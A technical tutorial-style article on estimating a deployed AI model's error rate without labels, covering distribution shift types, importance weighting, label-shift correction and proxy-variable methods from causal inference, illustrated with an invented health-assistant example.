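# Estimating a deployed model's error from unlabelled inputs with proxy variables

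## Deployment inputs without labels and an unrecorded mix of users

Developers usually measure how often an AI model is wrong by running it on test cases and marking its answers. The resulting error rate describes the people and questions in the test. Once the model is deployed, a different mix of people uses it, and generally nobody marks its answers. Unsupervised risk estimation is the task of estimating the error rate in use without marked answers from that setting. Proxy-variable methods are one approach, meant for cases where the test group and the actual users differ in something nobody recorded, such as what they intend to do with the answers. The developer replaces the missing variable with one that the test logs did record and that carries information about it.

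The evaluation population, P, is the people and inputs on which the developer tested the model and recorded its errors. The deployment population, Q, is the people and inputs the model meets in use, where nobody records errors. For an input X, the error L is 1 if the model's output is wrong or harmful and 0 otherwise, so the average of L over a population is the model's error rate on that population. The evaluation records contain X and L, and perhaps other logged variables, while the deployment logs contain X but not L. The goal is to estimate the average of L over Q for a model that stays fixed throughout. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) studies a harder version in which the estimator has no evaluation records.

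### Why the labels are missing

Researchers usually define the label, Y, as the correct answer for an input, and comparing the model's output with Y gives L. Open-ended advice seldom has one correct answer, so the label for such advice is a grader's verdict on the output.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) call fresh labels from the deployment population "prohibitively expensive and time-consuming", especially where that population keeps changing. Graders of advice about health or money also need professional knowledge. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) judged that such experts would need extensive training before their ratings agreed well enough, and used a language model as the grader instead.

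Some labels arrive late. A lender learns of a default months after making the loan, and a subscription service knows that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) give these examples in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* and add that engineers resort to monitoring the inputs for change, although the size of a change is a poor guide to the loss of accuracy.

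Privacy is the main obstacle to grading a health assistant's conversations. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's assistant without any researcher reading one. Software removed identifying details, and a language model wrote short summaries for the analysis. They had no record of what people did with the answers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, avoided the privacy problem by paying 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their histories, which contained 15,555 health conversations. This gave them real conversations to grade, but they came from crowdworkers willing to sell their chats, who may well want different things from the assistant than its other users do.

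### Why the task is impossible without assumptions

The error rate in deployment is a sum over all inputs x:

error rate in Q = Σ Q(x) × Q(L = 1 | x)

The deployment logs give the first factor, how common each input is. They contain no information about the second, the chance of error given that input. The evaluation records give this chance in P, but it may be different in Q. Without further assumptions, the error rate in Q could be anything from 0 to 1.

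Steinhardt and Liang give the example of a model trained to tell images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. If the two digits swap meanings at test time, the images look the same as before, but a model that was always right is now always wrong. More generally, Garg and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary classifiers, even someone who knew the whole evaluation distribution and the exact frequency of every deployment input could work out the accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift uniquely determined the probability of each label given each input. They also propose a practical estimator based on the model's confidence. On their benchmarks it predicted accuracy two to four times more closely than earlier methods, but they acknowledge that it too must fail under some shifts.

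### Three kinds of shift

An assumption about the shift is a claim about where the change between P and Q enters. In the diagrams below, an arrow means "affects", and the hidden factor U is an unrecorded property of the people or their circumstances whose frequency has changed. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) describes all three shifts as changes in U that reach the data by different routes.

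| Shift | Diagram | What changes from P to Q | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | hidden factor → input → label | how common each input is | the chance of each label, and so of an error, given the input |
| Label shift | hidden factor → label → input | how common each label is | the inputs that go with each label |
| Latent shift | hidden factor → input, hidden factor → label, input → label | how common each value of the hidden factor is | everything else, once the hidden factor is fixed |

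Even the choice between the first two rows matters a good deal. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) consider a pneumonia predictor whose only input is whether the patient coughs. In an invented example, the evaluation has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia and 80 of those cough, as do 180 of the other 900. The model predicts pneumonia for every patient who coughs, so it misses 20 cases and raises 180 false alarms, an error rate of 0.20. In deployment, half the patients cough.

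Perhaps a neighbouring clinic has started sending over its coughing patients. Pneumonia is still as likely as before among patients who cough and among those who don't, so this is covariate shift. The model is wrong about 69% of coughers (180 of 260) and 3% of everyone else (20 of 740), so with coughers now half the total, its error rate rises to 0.36. Or perhaps there is an outbreak, and pneumonia patients still cough 80% of the time and other patients 20%, which is label shift. Half the patients can then be coughing only if half have pneumonia, and the error rate is 0.20, as in the evaluation. The evaluation records and the deployment inputs are identical in both cases. Garg and colleagues use a similar construction to show that any method that is right under one of these shifts is wrong under the other.

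Leest and colleagues measured how far error estimates can be off when they assume the wrong cause of a change in the inputs. Their model predicted which customers would leave a music-streaming service. They lowered recorded user activity either by including more inactive users or by setting activity to zero in a random half of the rows, as a broken database join might. Importance weighting, which assumes covariate shift and counts evaluation records more heavily where their inputs are more common in deployment, missed the model's F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) by 0.01 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. An estimator that assumed the customers were the same and only the recording had changed missed by 0.41 and 0.05. In both cases, the estimator that assumed the wrong mechanism was less accurate than assuming no change in performance, which would have missed by 0.12 and 0.09.

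Researchers developed the proxy methods for latent shift. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two conditions: the frequencies of the hidden factor U differ, P(U) ≠ Q(U), and for any set V of the other variables, P(V | U) = Q(V | U). The paper gives the example of two hospitals whose patients differ in income and background. If income affects both a patient's record and the chance of disease given that record, then moving from one hospital to the other changes both the chance of disease given the record and the distribution of records given the disease. Corrections for covariate shift and for label shift therefore both give wrong results, and more data does not fix them.

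According to Reddy and colleagues, such factors are common and go unrecorded because of privacy rules, measurement error or the limits of data collection. For language models, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) point out in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that a text usually omits attributes of its writer, and that a model's numerical representation of the text loses some of its content. An estimate that adjusts only for the representation can therefore be too optimistic.

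The second condition in the definition of latent shift is strong because it requires the model to behave in deployment exactly as it did in evaluation towards people with the same value of U. This rules out pooling records from different model versions. For example, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk health answers rose with each version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries.

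### Conditional independence

Proxy methods also rely on conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Suppose Anna and Ben take the same train to work. It runs late one day in five, and on those days each of them has a 90% chance of being late. On other days each has a 10% chance, for separate reasons. A colleague who sees Anna arrive late should raise their estimate of the chance that Ben is late from 26% to 65%. But if the colleague has already checked whether the train was late, seeing Anna arrive late shouldn't change their estimate for Ben.

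Anna's arrival is a proxy for the train. In general, a proxy W is a logged variable that carries information about U but is unrelated to the input and the error once U is fixed. For the two hospitals, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest using the region where a patient lives as a proxy for income.

### A health assistant with two hidden intents

Some people ask an assistant health questions because they are studying, and others because they have a decision to make about their own care. The message often does not show which. Costa-Gomes and colleagues give the example "what are the side effects of metformin", a question about a diabetes drug that could come from idle curiosity or from someone worried about their own prescription. Their classifier assigns such questions to general information by default.

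The difference matters for safety. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, a language-model grader rated 33–48% of answers to questions about symptoms and conditions as high-risk, compared with 8–12% for general health information. Who is asking can also matter, even when the answer is identical. Kempermann and colleagues found that ratings for highly vulnerable users fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") once the grader knew the user's circumstances. These risk ratings came from a model, and nobody followed up on whether the users were harmed.

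Test sets also have their own mix of inputs. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, sorted 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks and found that 5.5% were about managing a chronic disease, which is the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Office visits are only a loose guide to what people ask a chatbot, but the benchmark mix is unlikely to match the mix in use.

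Suppose U takes two values, A for users who are studying and B for users who are making a personal decision. X is 1 if the message gives personal details and 0 otherwise. The numbers are invented.

| | A: studying | B: personal decision |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the evaluation population (P) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Share of the deployment population (Q) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Chance that the message gives personal details (X = 1) | 0.20 | 0.70 |
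| Chance of error if X = 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Chance of error if X = 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Averaging over the two kinds of message gives the error rate for each intent:

- A: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06
- B: 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.27

Averaging over the two intents gives the error rate in each population:

- Evaluation: 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.102
- Deployment: 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.6 × 0.27 = 0.186

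The developer measured an error of 0.102, but the true error in deployment is 0.186. The only visible sign of a problem is that 50% of messages now contain personal details, up from 30%.

This change is neither covariate shift nor label shift. Among messages with personal details, 47% come from B in the evaluation and 84% in deployment, so the chance of error on such a message rises from 0.193 to 0.268. On messages without personal details, it rises from 0.063 to 0.104. Under covariate shift, both chances would stay the same. Label shift, with error as the label, would require the share of wrong answers that are replies to messages with personal details to stay the same, but it rises from 57% in the evaluation to 72% in deployment.

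### Conditions for recovering the deployment figure

Coverage, or positivity, requires that every value of U found in deployment also occur in evaluation, because otherwise there are no records to reweight for the missing values. The assistant's evaluation meets this requirement because B makes up 20% of it. If the developer had tested the assistant only on medical students with exams to pass, no evaluation record would reflect the 0.27.

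A bridge function, m, is a function of observed variables, chosen so that its average within each value of U equals the average error there. For the assistant, m would have to average 0.06 over messages from people who are studying and 0.27 over messages from people making a decision. If the deployment logs contain the variables m needs, averaging m over those logs gives the assistant's average error, 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.6 × 0.27 = 0.186, and nobody has to know which group sent each message. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, took this idea from research on causal effects and used it to adapt predictors to a new population without recovering U.

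Some methods also require a concept variable, C, which is a recorded summary of the input. Within each hidden group, the input affects the label only through C. For example, if the input is a patient's raw measurements and the label is the diagnosis, C can be a doctor's note on whether an infection is present and how far it has spread. For patients with the same value of U, the note has to capture everything in the measurements that matters to the diagnosis.

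The rank condition, which statisticians also call completeness, requires the observed variables to vary with U in enough different ways to distinguish its values. In the example, people with the two intents give personal details at different rates, 0.2 and 0.7, so a function of X can have a different average for each intent. If both groups gave personal details half the time, every function of X would have the same average in both, and none could match 0.06 in one and 0.27 in the other. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) calls a proxy imperfect when it has a similar problem, in that several values of U can produce the same distribution of proxy values.

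## Reweighting evaluation results by what the logs record

Before looking for a proxy, a developer can try corrections that use only variables present in both the evaluation records and the deployment logs. These corrections give some evaluation records more weight than others, so that these variables have the same distribution as in deployment. Changes in the inputs tend to matter for language models. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared users' prompts with the data developers had used to tune the models, and found that larger differences were associated with worse performance after deployment.

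### Weighting by the input

Importance weighting multiplies each recorded error by the input's share of deployment divided by its share of the evaluation:

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

estimated error rate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × Lᵢ

The sum runs over the n evaluation records. An input that makes up 2% of the evaluation and 6% of deployment gets a weight of 3, so it counts as if it made up 6% of the evaluation. As n grows, the estimate approaches Σ Q(x) × P(L = 1 | x). This is the deployment error rate under covariate shift, if every input that occurs in deployment can also occur in the evaluation.

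For the health assistant, messages with personal details make up 30% of the evaluation and 50% of deployment, so they get a weight of 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67. The other messages get 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71. The error rates that the developer measured on the two kinds of message were 0.193 and 0.063, which gives

0.5 × 0.193 + 0.5 × 0.063 = 0.128

The unweighted figure was 0.102 and the true one is 0.186, so weighting closes about 31% of the gap.

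Nearly every real message is different, so a developer can't count how common each one is. The usual substitute is a classifier trained to tell evaluation inputs from deployment inputs. If it gives an input a probability h(x) of coming from deployment, the input's weight is h(x) / (1 − h(x)), multiplied by the number of evaluation inputs over the number of deployment inputs.

### What a hidden factor leaves uncorrected

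The remaining 0.058 comes from the hidden factor. Let r(x, u) be the chance of error on input x when it comes from a user in group u. Under latent shift, r is the same in evaluation and deployment. But each kind of message comes from a mixture of groups, and the mixture changes:

P(L = 1 | x) = Σ P(u | x) × r(x, u)

Q(L = 1 | x) = Σ Q(u | x) × r(x, u)

Both sums run over the groups u. Importance weighting uses the first line where it needs the second. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over the deployment inputs gives the bias:

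true error − weighted estimate = Σₓ Q(x) × Σᵤ [Q(u | x) − P(u | x)] × r(x, u)

With only two groups, this becomes

Σₓ Q(x) × [Q(B | x) − P(B | x)] × [r(x, B) − r(x, A)]

For the health assistant, the terms are:

- Messages with personal details: 0.5 × (0.84 − 0.467) × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.037
- Messages without: 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.086) × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.021

The share of users making a personal decision rose from 20% to 60%, which multiplies the odds that a given message comes from one of them by six. The assistant also makes more errors for these users on both kinds of message, so the weighted estimate is too low.

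More data doesn't help, because the number of records isn't in the formula. With 10,000 evaluation records, a 95% confidence interval around the weighted estimate would run from about 0.120 to 0.136. With a million, it would run from 0.127 to 0.129, which would make the developer more confident in a wrong estimate. Collecting more deployment logs would only let the developer confirm that half the messages contain personal details.

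Weighting at least moved this estimate in the right direction, but Leest and colleagues found a case where it increased the error. When they changed both the mix of customers and the way the system recorded their activity, the importance-weighted estimate of the model's F1 score was off by 0.11, while the estimate that assumed no change was off by 0.06.

### Richer inputs and the cost of large weights

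The bias disappears if the two groups have the same error rate on the same input, or if the input reveals which group the user is in. A developer can therefore reduce the bias by logging more information that helps distinguish the groups. Suppose the logs also show whether the user opened the assistant from a pharmacy's website, which 90% of people making a decision do, compared with 10% of people studying. Suppose also that, within each group, this signal is unrelated to the message and to the error. Weighting on both the message and the signal gives 0.159, which is closer to 0.186 but still well below it, even though the signal matches the user's intent 90% of the time.

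Better weights also tend to be more uneven, and uneven weights make an estimate noisier. The effective sample size measures this cost:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

It equals n when all the weights are the same, and falls as a few records come to dominate. For 10,000 evaluation records of the health assistant:

| Variables used for the weights | Estimated error | Share of gap closed | Effective sample size |
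|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.102 | 0% | 10,000 |
| Personal details | 0.128 | 31% | 8,400 |
| Personal details and pharmacy signal | 0.159 | 68% | 6,200 |
| Intent itself, if it were recorded | 0.186 | 100% | 5,000 |

The last row requires weights of 0.5 for people who are studying and 3 for people making a decision. These weights would halve the effective sample size even if the developer knew everyone's intent.

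Weighting can reduce the effective sample size similarly when the units are models. *PowerBench* (2026), a study of bias in how language models handle requests that shift power, weighted 23 models by their share of real usage, which left an effective sample size of 12.4 models. That analysis excluded GPT-5.6 Luna, but the main results included it because the aim was to measure bias in real traffic, where requests were unevenly distributed.

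### Choosing which variables to weight on

Adding every available feature can make matters worse. A feature that has nothing to do with errors may still differ so much between evaluation and deployment that few evaluation records resemble the deployment inputs, and those few get enormous weights. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Mandoline*, had developers write slicing functions, which are yes-or-no tests such as whether an image is blurry or whether a comment mentions women. If g(x) is the set of answers for input x, the weight is

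w(x) = Q(g(x)) / P(g(x))

In one test, raising the share of blurry photographs from 1% to 30% lowered a face classifier's accuracy from 97.4% to 95.6%. Estimates of the new accuracy were off by an average of 0.16 percentage points when weighted on blurriness, 0.53 points with classifier-based weights on the image features, and 1.74 points with no correction. A harder test used results on one collection of sentence pairs to predict accuracy on a more varied collection, with slices that captured only part of the difference. Across eight models, the estimates were off by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 6.2 without correction.

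The Mandoline error bound includes a term for relevant properties that the developer didn't turn into slices. Like the bias formula above, this term grows with the change in how common those properties are among inputs that otherwise look the same. Chen, Goel and colleagues assume that the chance of each label given the full input stays fixed, so a missing property is always something in the input that another slice could capture. In their most difficult test, adding slices reduced the error from 16.9 points to 5.9, and adding the classifier-based weights as one more slice reduced it to 0.6. But a slice can't capture information that isn't in the input, and someone's reason for asking about metformin may not be in the message.

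The model's own answers can also serve as recorded variables. In *Online Adaptive Metrics for Model Evaluation on Non-representative Offline Test Data*, Piovano, Le and colleagues at Amazon weighted test records by the pair of answers that the current model and its planned replacement gave. Each pair's weight is its share of live traffic divided by its share of the test set. This works if inputs that receive the same pair of answers have the same mix of true labels in the test set as in live traffic. In one task, which matched research papers to conferences by title, the current model's accuracy was 0.510 on a deliberately skewed sample of 100 titles. Weighting raised the estimate to 0.695, close to the true 0.727. But they drew the skewed sample from the live data according to the pairs of answers, which guaranteed that the assumption held apart from sampling noise.

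Population weighting applies the same method to groups of people, with deployment shares from a census or usage statistics. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested tools that guess people's race or ethnicity from their names, using a sample of 17,998 names that deliberately over-represented minority voters. Weighting the results to US Census proportions raised the accuracy of the surname-only version of one tool, WRU, from 63.5% to 80.1%, because such tools do well on White names and White people make up 61% of the weighted population. The accuracy of another tool, rethnicity, fell from 73.7% to 70.4%, which moved it from third place to last among the seven entries that used no language model.

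Reweighting doesn't always change how models rank. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, in three ways. One of them doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The scores of the 15 models changed, but their order stayed the same.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmarks publish deployment-weighted scores for a few standard settings "when possible". Most would need extra data to do this. HELM, which covers many scenarios, would need figures for how often each scenario occurs and how much is at stake in it. Chatbot Arena, where people compare models on their own prompts, would need weights for the target population. Some studies record who their raters are. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people across 22 demographic strata to evaluate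 28 models. A developer can use records like these to weight results by age, ethnicity or politics, but not by why someone is asking.

Weighted scores are also expensive when each answer needs an expert grader. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, derive a score that combines a small number of grades with a cheap signal available for every test item, such as another model's verdict. Each item gets the weight Q(z) / P(z), where z is a recorded property such as its difficulty. The score is then

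weighted accuracy on graded items − β × (weighted average signal on graded items − weighted average signal on all items)

If the graded items have higher signal values than the rest, the second term corrects for that. The coefficient β sets the size of the correction and serves only to reduce random error. A constant bias in the signal cancels out in the subtraction, but the signal helps only if it carries information about which answers are correct. In experiments on eight benchmarks, the version that estimates accuracy separately at each value of z had a mean squared error about 5.5 times smaller than the estimate from grades alone. Zhang and colleagues describe the deployment-weighted version as a theoretical extension and did not test it. Their proof requires known, bounded weights and covariate shift on z, meaning that items with the same z behave the same way in both populations. An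 unrecorded difference in intent can violate the assumption about items with the same z.

### Correcting for a change in the labels

For label shift, the right weights are w(y) = Q(y) / P(y), with y the true label. Nobody observes Q(y) in deployment. Lipton and colleagues infer it from the model's predictions ŷ, using the fact that under label shift a fixed model makes each prediction equally often for a given true label in both populations:

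Q(ŷ) = Σ P(ŷ, y) × w(y)

The sum runs over the true labels, and there is one equation for each possible prediction. The left side comes from the deployment logs. The values P(ŷ, y) come from the evaluation and form the confusion matrix C, which records how often each prediction occurs with each true label. If μ is the list of prediction frequencies in deployment, the solution is w = C⁻¹μ.

In the pneumonia example, the model predicts pneumonia for everyone who coughs. Of the evaluation patients, 8% have pneumonia and cough, 18% cough without having it, 2% have it without coughing, and 72% have neither. Half the deployment patients cough, so

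0.50 = 0.08 × w(pneumonia) + 0.18 × w(no pneumonia)

0.50 = 0.02 × w(pneumonia) + 0.72 × w(no pneumonia)

The weights are 5 and 0.556, so pneumonia has risen from 10% of patients to 50%. The error rate is 5 × 0.02 + 0.556 × 0.18 = 0.20.

This works even if the model is inaccurate, as long as its confusion matrix is invertible. If patients with and without pneumonia coughed equally often, no deployment data could reveal how many had the disease. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound that loosens as the classes become harder to tell apart and as the weights get larger. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a maximum-likelihood alternative and a variant that uses the model's predicted probabilities instead of its single best guess. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) provides provably tighter confidence regions for the weights.

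The label-shift correction gives a badly wrong estimate for the health assistant when the error is treated as the label and personal details as its predictor. In the evaluation, 57% of wrong answers and 27% of right answers were replies to messages with personal details. With those percentages fixed, the share of messages with personal details could reach 50% only if the error rate rose to 0.77. The true rate is 0.186, so even the uncorrected estimate of 0.102 is much closer. The correction attributes the whole change in the messages to a rise in errors, but the cause was a change in who was asking.

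Labels and inputs can also change together. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, assume that the joint distribution of the label and a few recorded features changes, while the distribution of all other features given these stays the same. Their method, SEES, reweights the evaluation inputs to match the deployment inputs, using weights that depend only on the label and those few features. The other features must differ enough between labels to determine the weights, much as the confusion matrix must be invertible.

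One test of SEES used COVID-19 test records with a simulated new variant. In the evaluation data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. In deployment, 50% of younger people and 80% of older people did. The true change in the model's accuracy was 15.5 points. SEES estimated 16.7, label-shift correction 26.3 and a covariate-shift method 1.6. SEES could find this change because the data included age. On real differences between US states and between years, the two versions of SEES had typical errors of 1.7 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the other two methods.

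### Estimating error from the model's confidence

Many classifiers attach a probability to each prediction. If the probabilities are calibrated, so that predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, a developer can estimate accuracy by averaging the confidence over unlabelled inputs. But a model calibrated on one population is often miscalibrated on another. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, recalibrate it for each new batch of data. Their method, PAPE, has three steps for a classifier that predicts 0 or 1:

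1. Train a second classifier to tell evaluation inputs from deployment inputs, and convert its output into importance weights.
2. Use the weighted evaluation records to fit a function, c, that converts the model's score into the chance that the true label is 1.
3. For each deployment input, take c as the chance of error if the model predicts 0 and 1 − c if it predicts 1, then average these chances.

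The estimated error rate is off by at most the average calibration error of c in deployment. The same approach works for other measures, including F1.

Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census data, with tasks such as predicting income and employment. They trained five types of classifier for each state on data from 2015, used 2016 as the evaluation, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. This gave 959 combinations of model and dataset and 36,557 batches. They measured each miss relative to the random variation to expect in a batch of that size. For accuracy, the average misses were:

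| Method | Average miss |
|---|---|
| PAPE | 0.97 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 |
| Calibrated confidence without weights | 1.08 |
| Confidence threshold (the method of Garg and colleagues) | 1.58 |
| Assuming no change | 1.62 |

Even if performance were stable, sampling noise would produce a miss of about 0.8, so the top three methods had little room to improve. Covariate shift was evidently a reasonable approximation for these census tasks over two years.

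Białek and colleagues state that PAPE will not work if the chance of a label given the input changes, and that it can't calibrate predictions for inputs unlike any in the evaluation. It also performs best when there are few input variables. If the health assistant's confidence scores were perfectly calibrated on the evaluation records, they would put the chance of error at 0.193 for messages with personal details and 0.063 for the rest. The average chance of error over the deployment messages is again 0.128.

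### Combining a rating model with weights

Evaluations that rely on human raters have two further problems: the raters may differ from the target population, and some of them skip items. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, address both by combining weights with a model that predicts ratings. Let z be everything recorded about a rater and a conversation, μ(z) the predicted rating, and α(z) the weight Q(z) / P(z) divided by the chance that the rater completes the rating. The estimate is

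average of μ(z) over Q + average of α(z) × [rating − μ(z)] over P

The first term is the average predicted rating in deployment. The second corrects it using the prediction errors measured in the evaluation, with skipped ratings counted as zero in the average. If the rating model is right, its errors average to zero, so faulty weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights are right, the second term removes any bias in the rating model. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because only the model or the weights have to be right.

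To improve the rating model, Guerdan and colleagues gave it persona ratings, which are scores from a language model told to answer as a person of a certain age, race or education. These are another input to μ, so poor ones make the estimate less precise but don't necessarily bias it. They also found that estimating α directly, with an objective called the Riesz loss, worked better than estimating its numerator and denominator separately.

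Two of their tests used real conversations with partly simulated data. For PRISM, the evaluation data were conversations on controversial topics, the deployment data were unguided conversations, and GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings of helpfulness from 1 to 100. For DICES, human raters scored harmfulness from 1 to 4. The evaluation conversations covered a single type of harm, and the deployment conversations covered several. In both tests, the raters' demographics also changed between evaluation and deployment. The table gives the average miss and how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average.

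| Method | PRISM: miss | PRISM: interval correct | DICES: miss | DICES: interval correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weights alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Rating model alone | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Doubly robust, with Riesz loss | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

Weighting alone did worse than no correction. Weights based on text can become extreme, and a simple weighted average does nothing to offset them. The doubly robust intervals were far better, although their coverage on DICES was still below the nominal 95%.

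Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, developed a related estimator for settings where past decisions determine which outcomes are observed. On intensive-care records, it tracked the true error more closely than methods that corrected for only the missing outcomes or only the change in patients. Their labels, like the ratings in the previous method, may be missing for reasons that depend on recorded variables. User feedback is harder to correct because whether people give it often depends on the quality of the answer. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed language model whose quality was estimated at 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction, because people are more likely to respond when something has gone wrong.

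Guerdan and colleagues also assume that people and conversations with the same recorded characteristics z get the same ratings, on average, in both populations. They leave the effect of violating this assumption to future work. For the health assistant, suppose a crude rating model predicts an error rate of 0.10 for every message. The first term is then 0.10, the weighted correction adds 0.028, and the estimate is 0.128. If the rating model instead correctly predicts error rates of 0.193 and 0.063, the first term is already 0.128 and the correction is zero.

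## Estimating average error with a proxy recorded only in evaluation

The corrections so far adjust only for variables that the developer can see in both populations, so they miss any change in intent that those variables don't reflect. The developer can correct for such changes with a proxy for intent, even if the proxy is recorded only in evaluation. The method comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments, where hidden differences between people cause a similar problem.

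### Proximal causal inference

Suppose doctors give an experimental drug mainly to patients in poor health. Untreated patients may then survive longer even if the drug works, because they were healthier to begin with. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain confounding. A confounder is a factor, such as earlier health, that affects both who gets the treatment and how patients fare. If the records include earlier health, a statistician can compare treated and untreated patients who were equally healthy beforehand and average the differences over the whole population.

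Often the records contain only a proxy. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of HIV therapy, which doctors used to start partly based on a patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune cells in the blood. The count is an error-prone reading taken at one moment, but the disease's progress depends on the actual state of the immune system. That state can differ between patients with the same count, so comparing patients with equal counts leaves some of the bias.

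Greenland suggested in 1980 that adjusting for a two-valued proxy of a confounder generally reduces the bias but can't remove all of it. In 2008, Greenland and Lash showed how to remove it completely, but their method requires the proxy's error rates (how often it takes each value for each value of the confounder), which are usually unknown. *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference* (Kuroki and Pearl, 2014) derives conditions under which proxies are enough without an external study to measure the rates. With two proxies, an analyst can sometimes work out the error rates of one from how the recorded variables vary together.

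Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) proved in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* that, with two suitable proxies, the effect can be calculated from observed frequencies alone, without the error rates. This holds even when many different sets of error rates fit the data equally well. They also let one of the proxies affect the outcome directly, which Kuroki and Pearl could allow only when all the variables followed a joint normal distribution. This matters for error estimation because a user's message is a proxy for intent and also affects whether the model makes an error.

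Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues built these results into a general framework, proximal causal inference, and extended it to treatments that change over time. The analyst must sort the recorded variables into common causes of treatment and outcome, treatment-side proxies and outcome-side proxies. Epidemiologists already used similar variables, which they called negative controls. Cui, Pu and colleagues (2020), in *Semiparametric proximal causal inference*, describe a study of COVID-19 vaccination that used people's visits for other immunisations before December 2020 and their later diagnoses of conditions such as injuries. A vaccine doesn't prevent injuries, so a difference in injuries between vaccinated and unvaccinated people suggests that the two groups differ in some way other than vaccination.

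### The same problem in evaluation and deployment

Patients who received a treatment have one mix of hidden characteristics, and the whole population has another. To estimate the average outcome if everyone had received it, a statistician keeps the treated outcomes within each hidden group and changes the mix. Estimating deployment error requires the same calculation:

| Causal inference | Error estimation |
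|---|---|
| Patients who received the treatment | Evaluation population, P |
| The whole population | Deployment population, Q |
| Outcome | Error, L |
| Hidden confounder | Hidden factor, U |
| Proxy recorded for everyone | Input, X |
| Proxy needed only for treated patients | Proxy, W |

The last row shows why the deployment logs don't have to contain W. Miao and colleagues' formula uses one of the two proxies only in frequencies among people who received the treatment.

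### Deriving the estimator

The derivation requires the conditions introduced earlier: coverage, unchanged behaviour within each hidden group, and a proxy W that is unrelated to X and L within each group in the evaluation. The rank condition must hold for both X and W.

Start with a bridge function m(X), whose average within each hidden group equals the group's average error. Write E_P and E_Q for averages over the evaluation and deployment populations. The deployment error is then the average of m over the deployment inputs:

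| Average error in deployment | Reason |
|---|---|
| = Σ Q(u) × E_Q[L given u] | Splits the average by hidden group |
| = Σ Q(u) × E_P[L given u] | Coverage and unchanged behaviour |
| = Σ Q(u) × E_P[m(X) given u] | m is a bridge |
| = Σ Q(u) × E_Q[m(X) given u] | Unchanged behaviour |
| = E_Q[m(X)] | Puts the groups back together |

The rank condition on X guarantees that a bridge exists. If there are finitely many groups and no group's input distribution is a combination of the others', then for any list of group averages, some function of X has those averages.

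The developer can't check m within each hidden group, but can check it within each value of W. Let g(u) be the average of L − m(X) in group u, which is the amount by which m misses that group's error. Because W is unrelated to X and L within a group, the miss for that group is the same whatever the value of W. Therefore

E_P[L − m(X) | W = w] = Σ P(u | w) × g(u)

A bridge has g(u) = 0 for every group, so the left side is zero at every value of W. This gives the developer an equation that contains only recorded variables:

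E_P[L − m(X) | W = w] = 0 for every w

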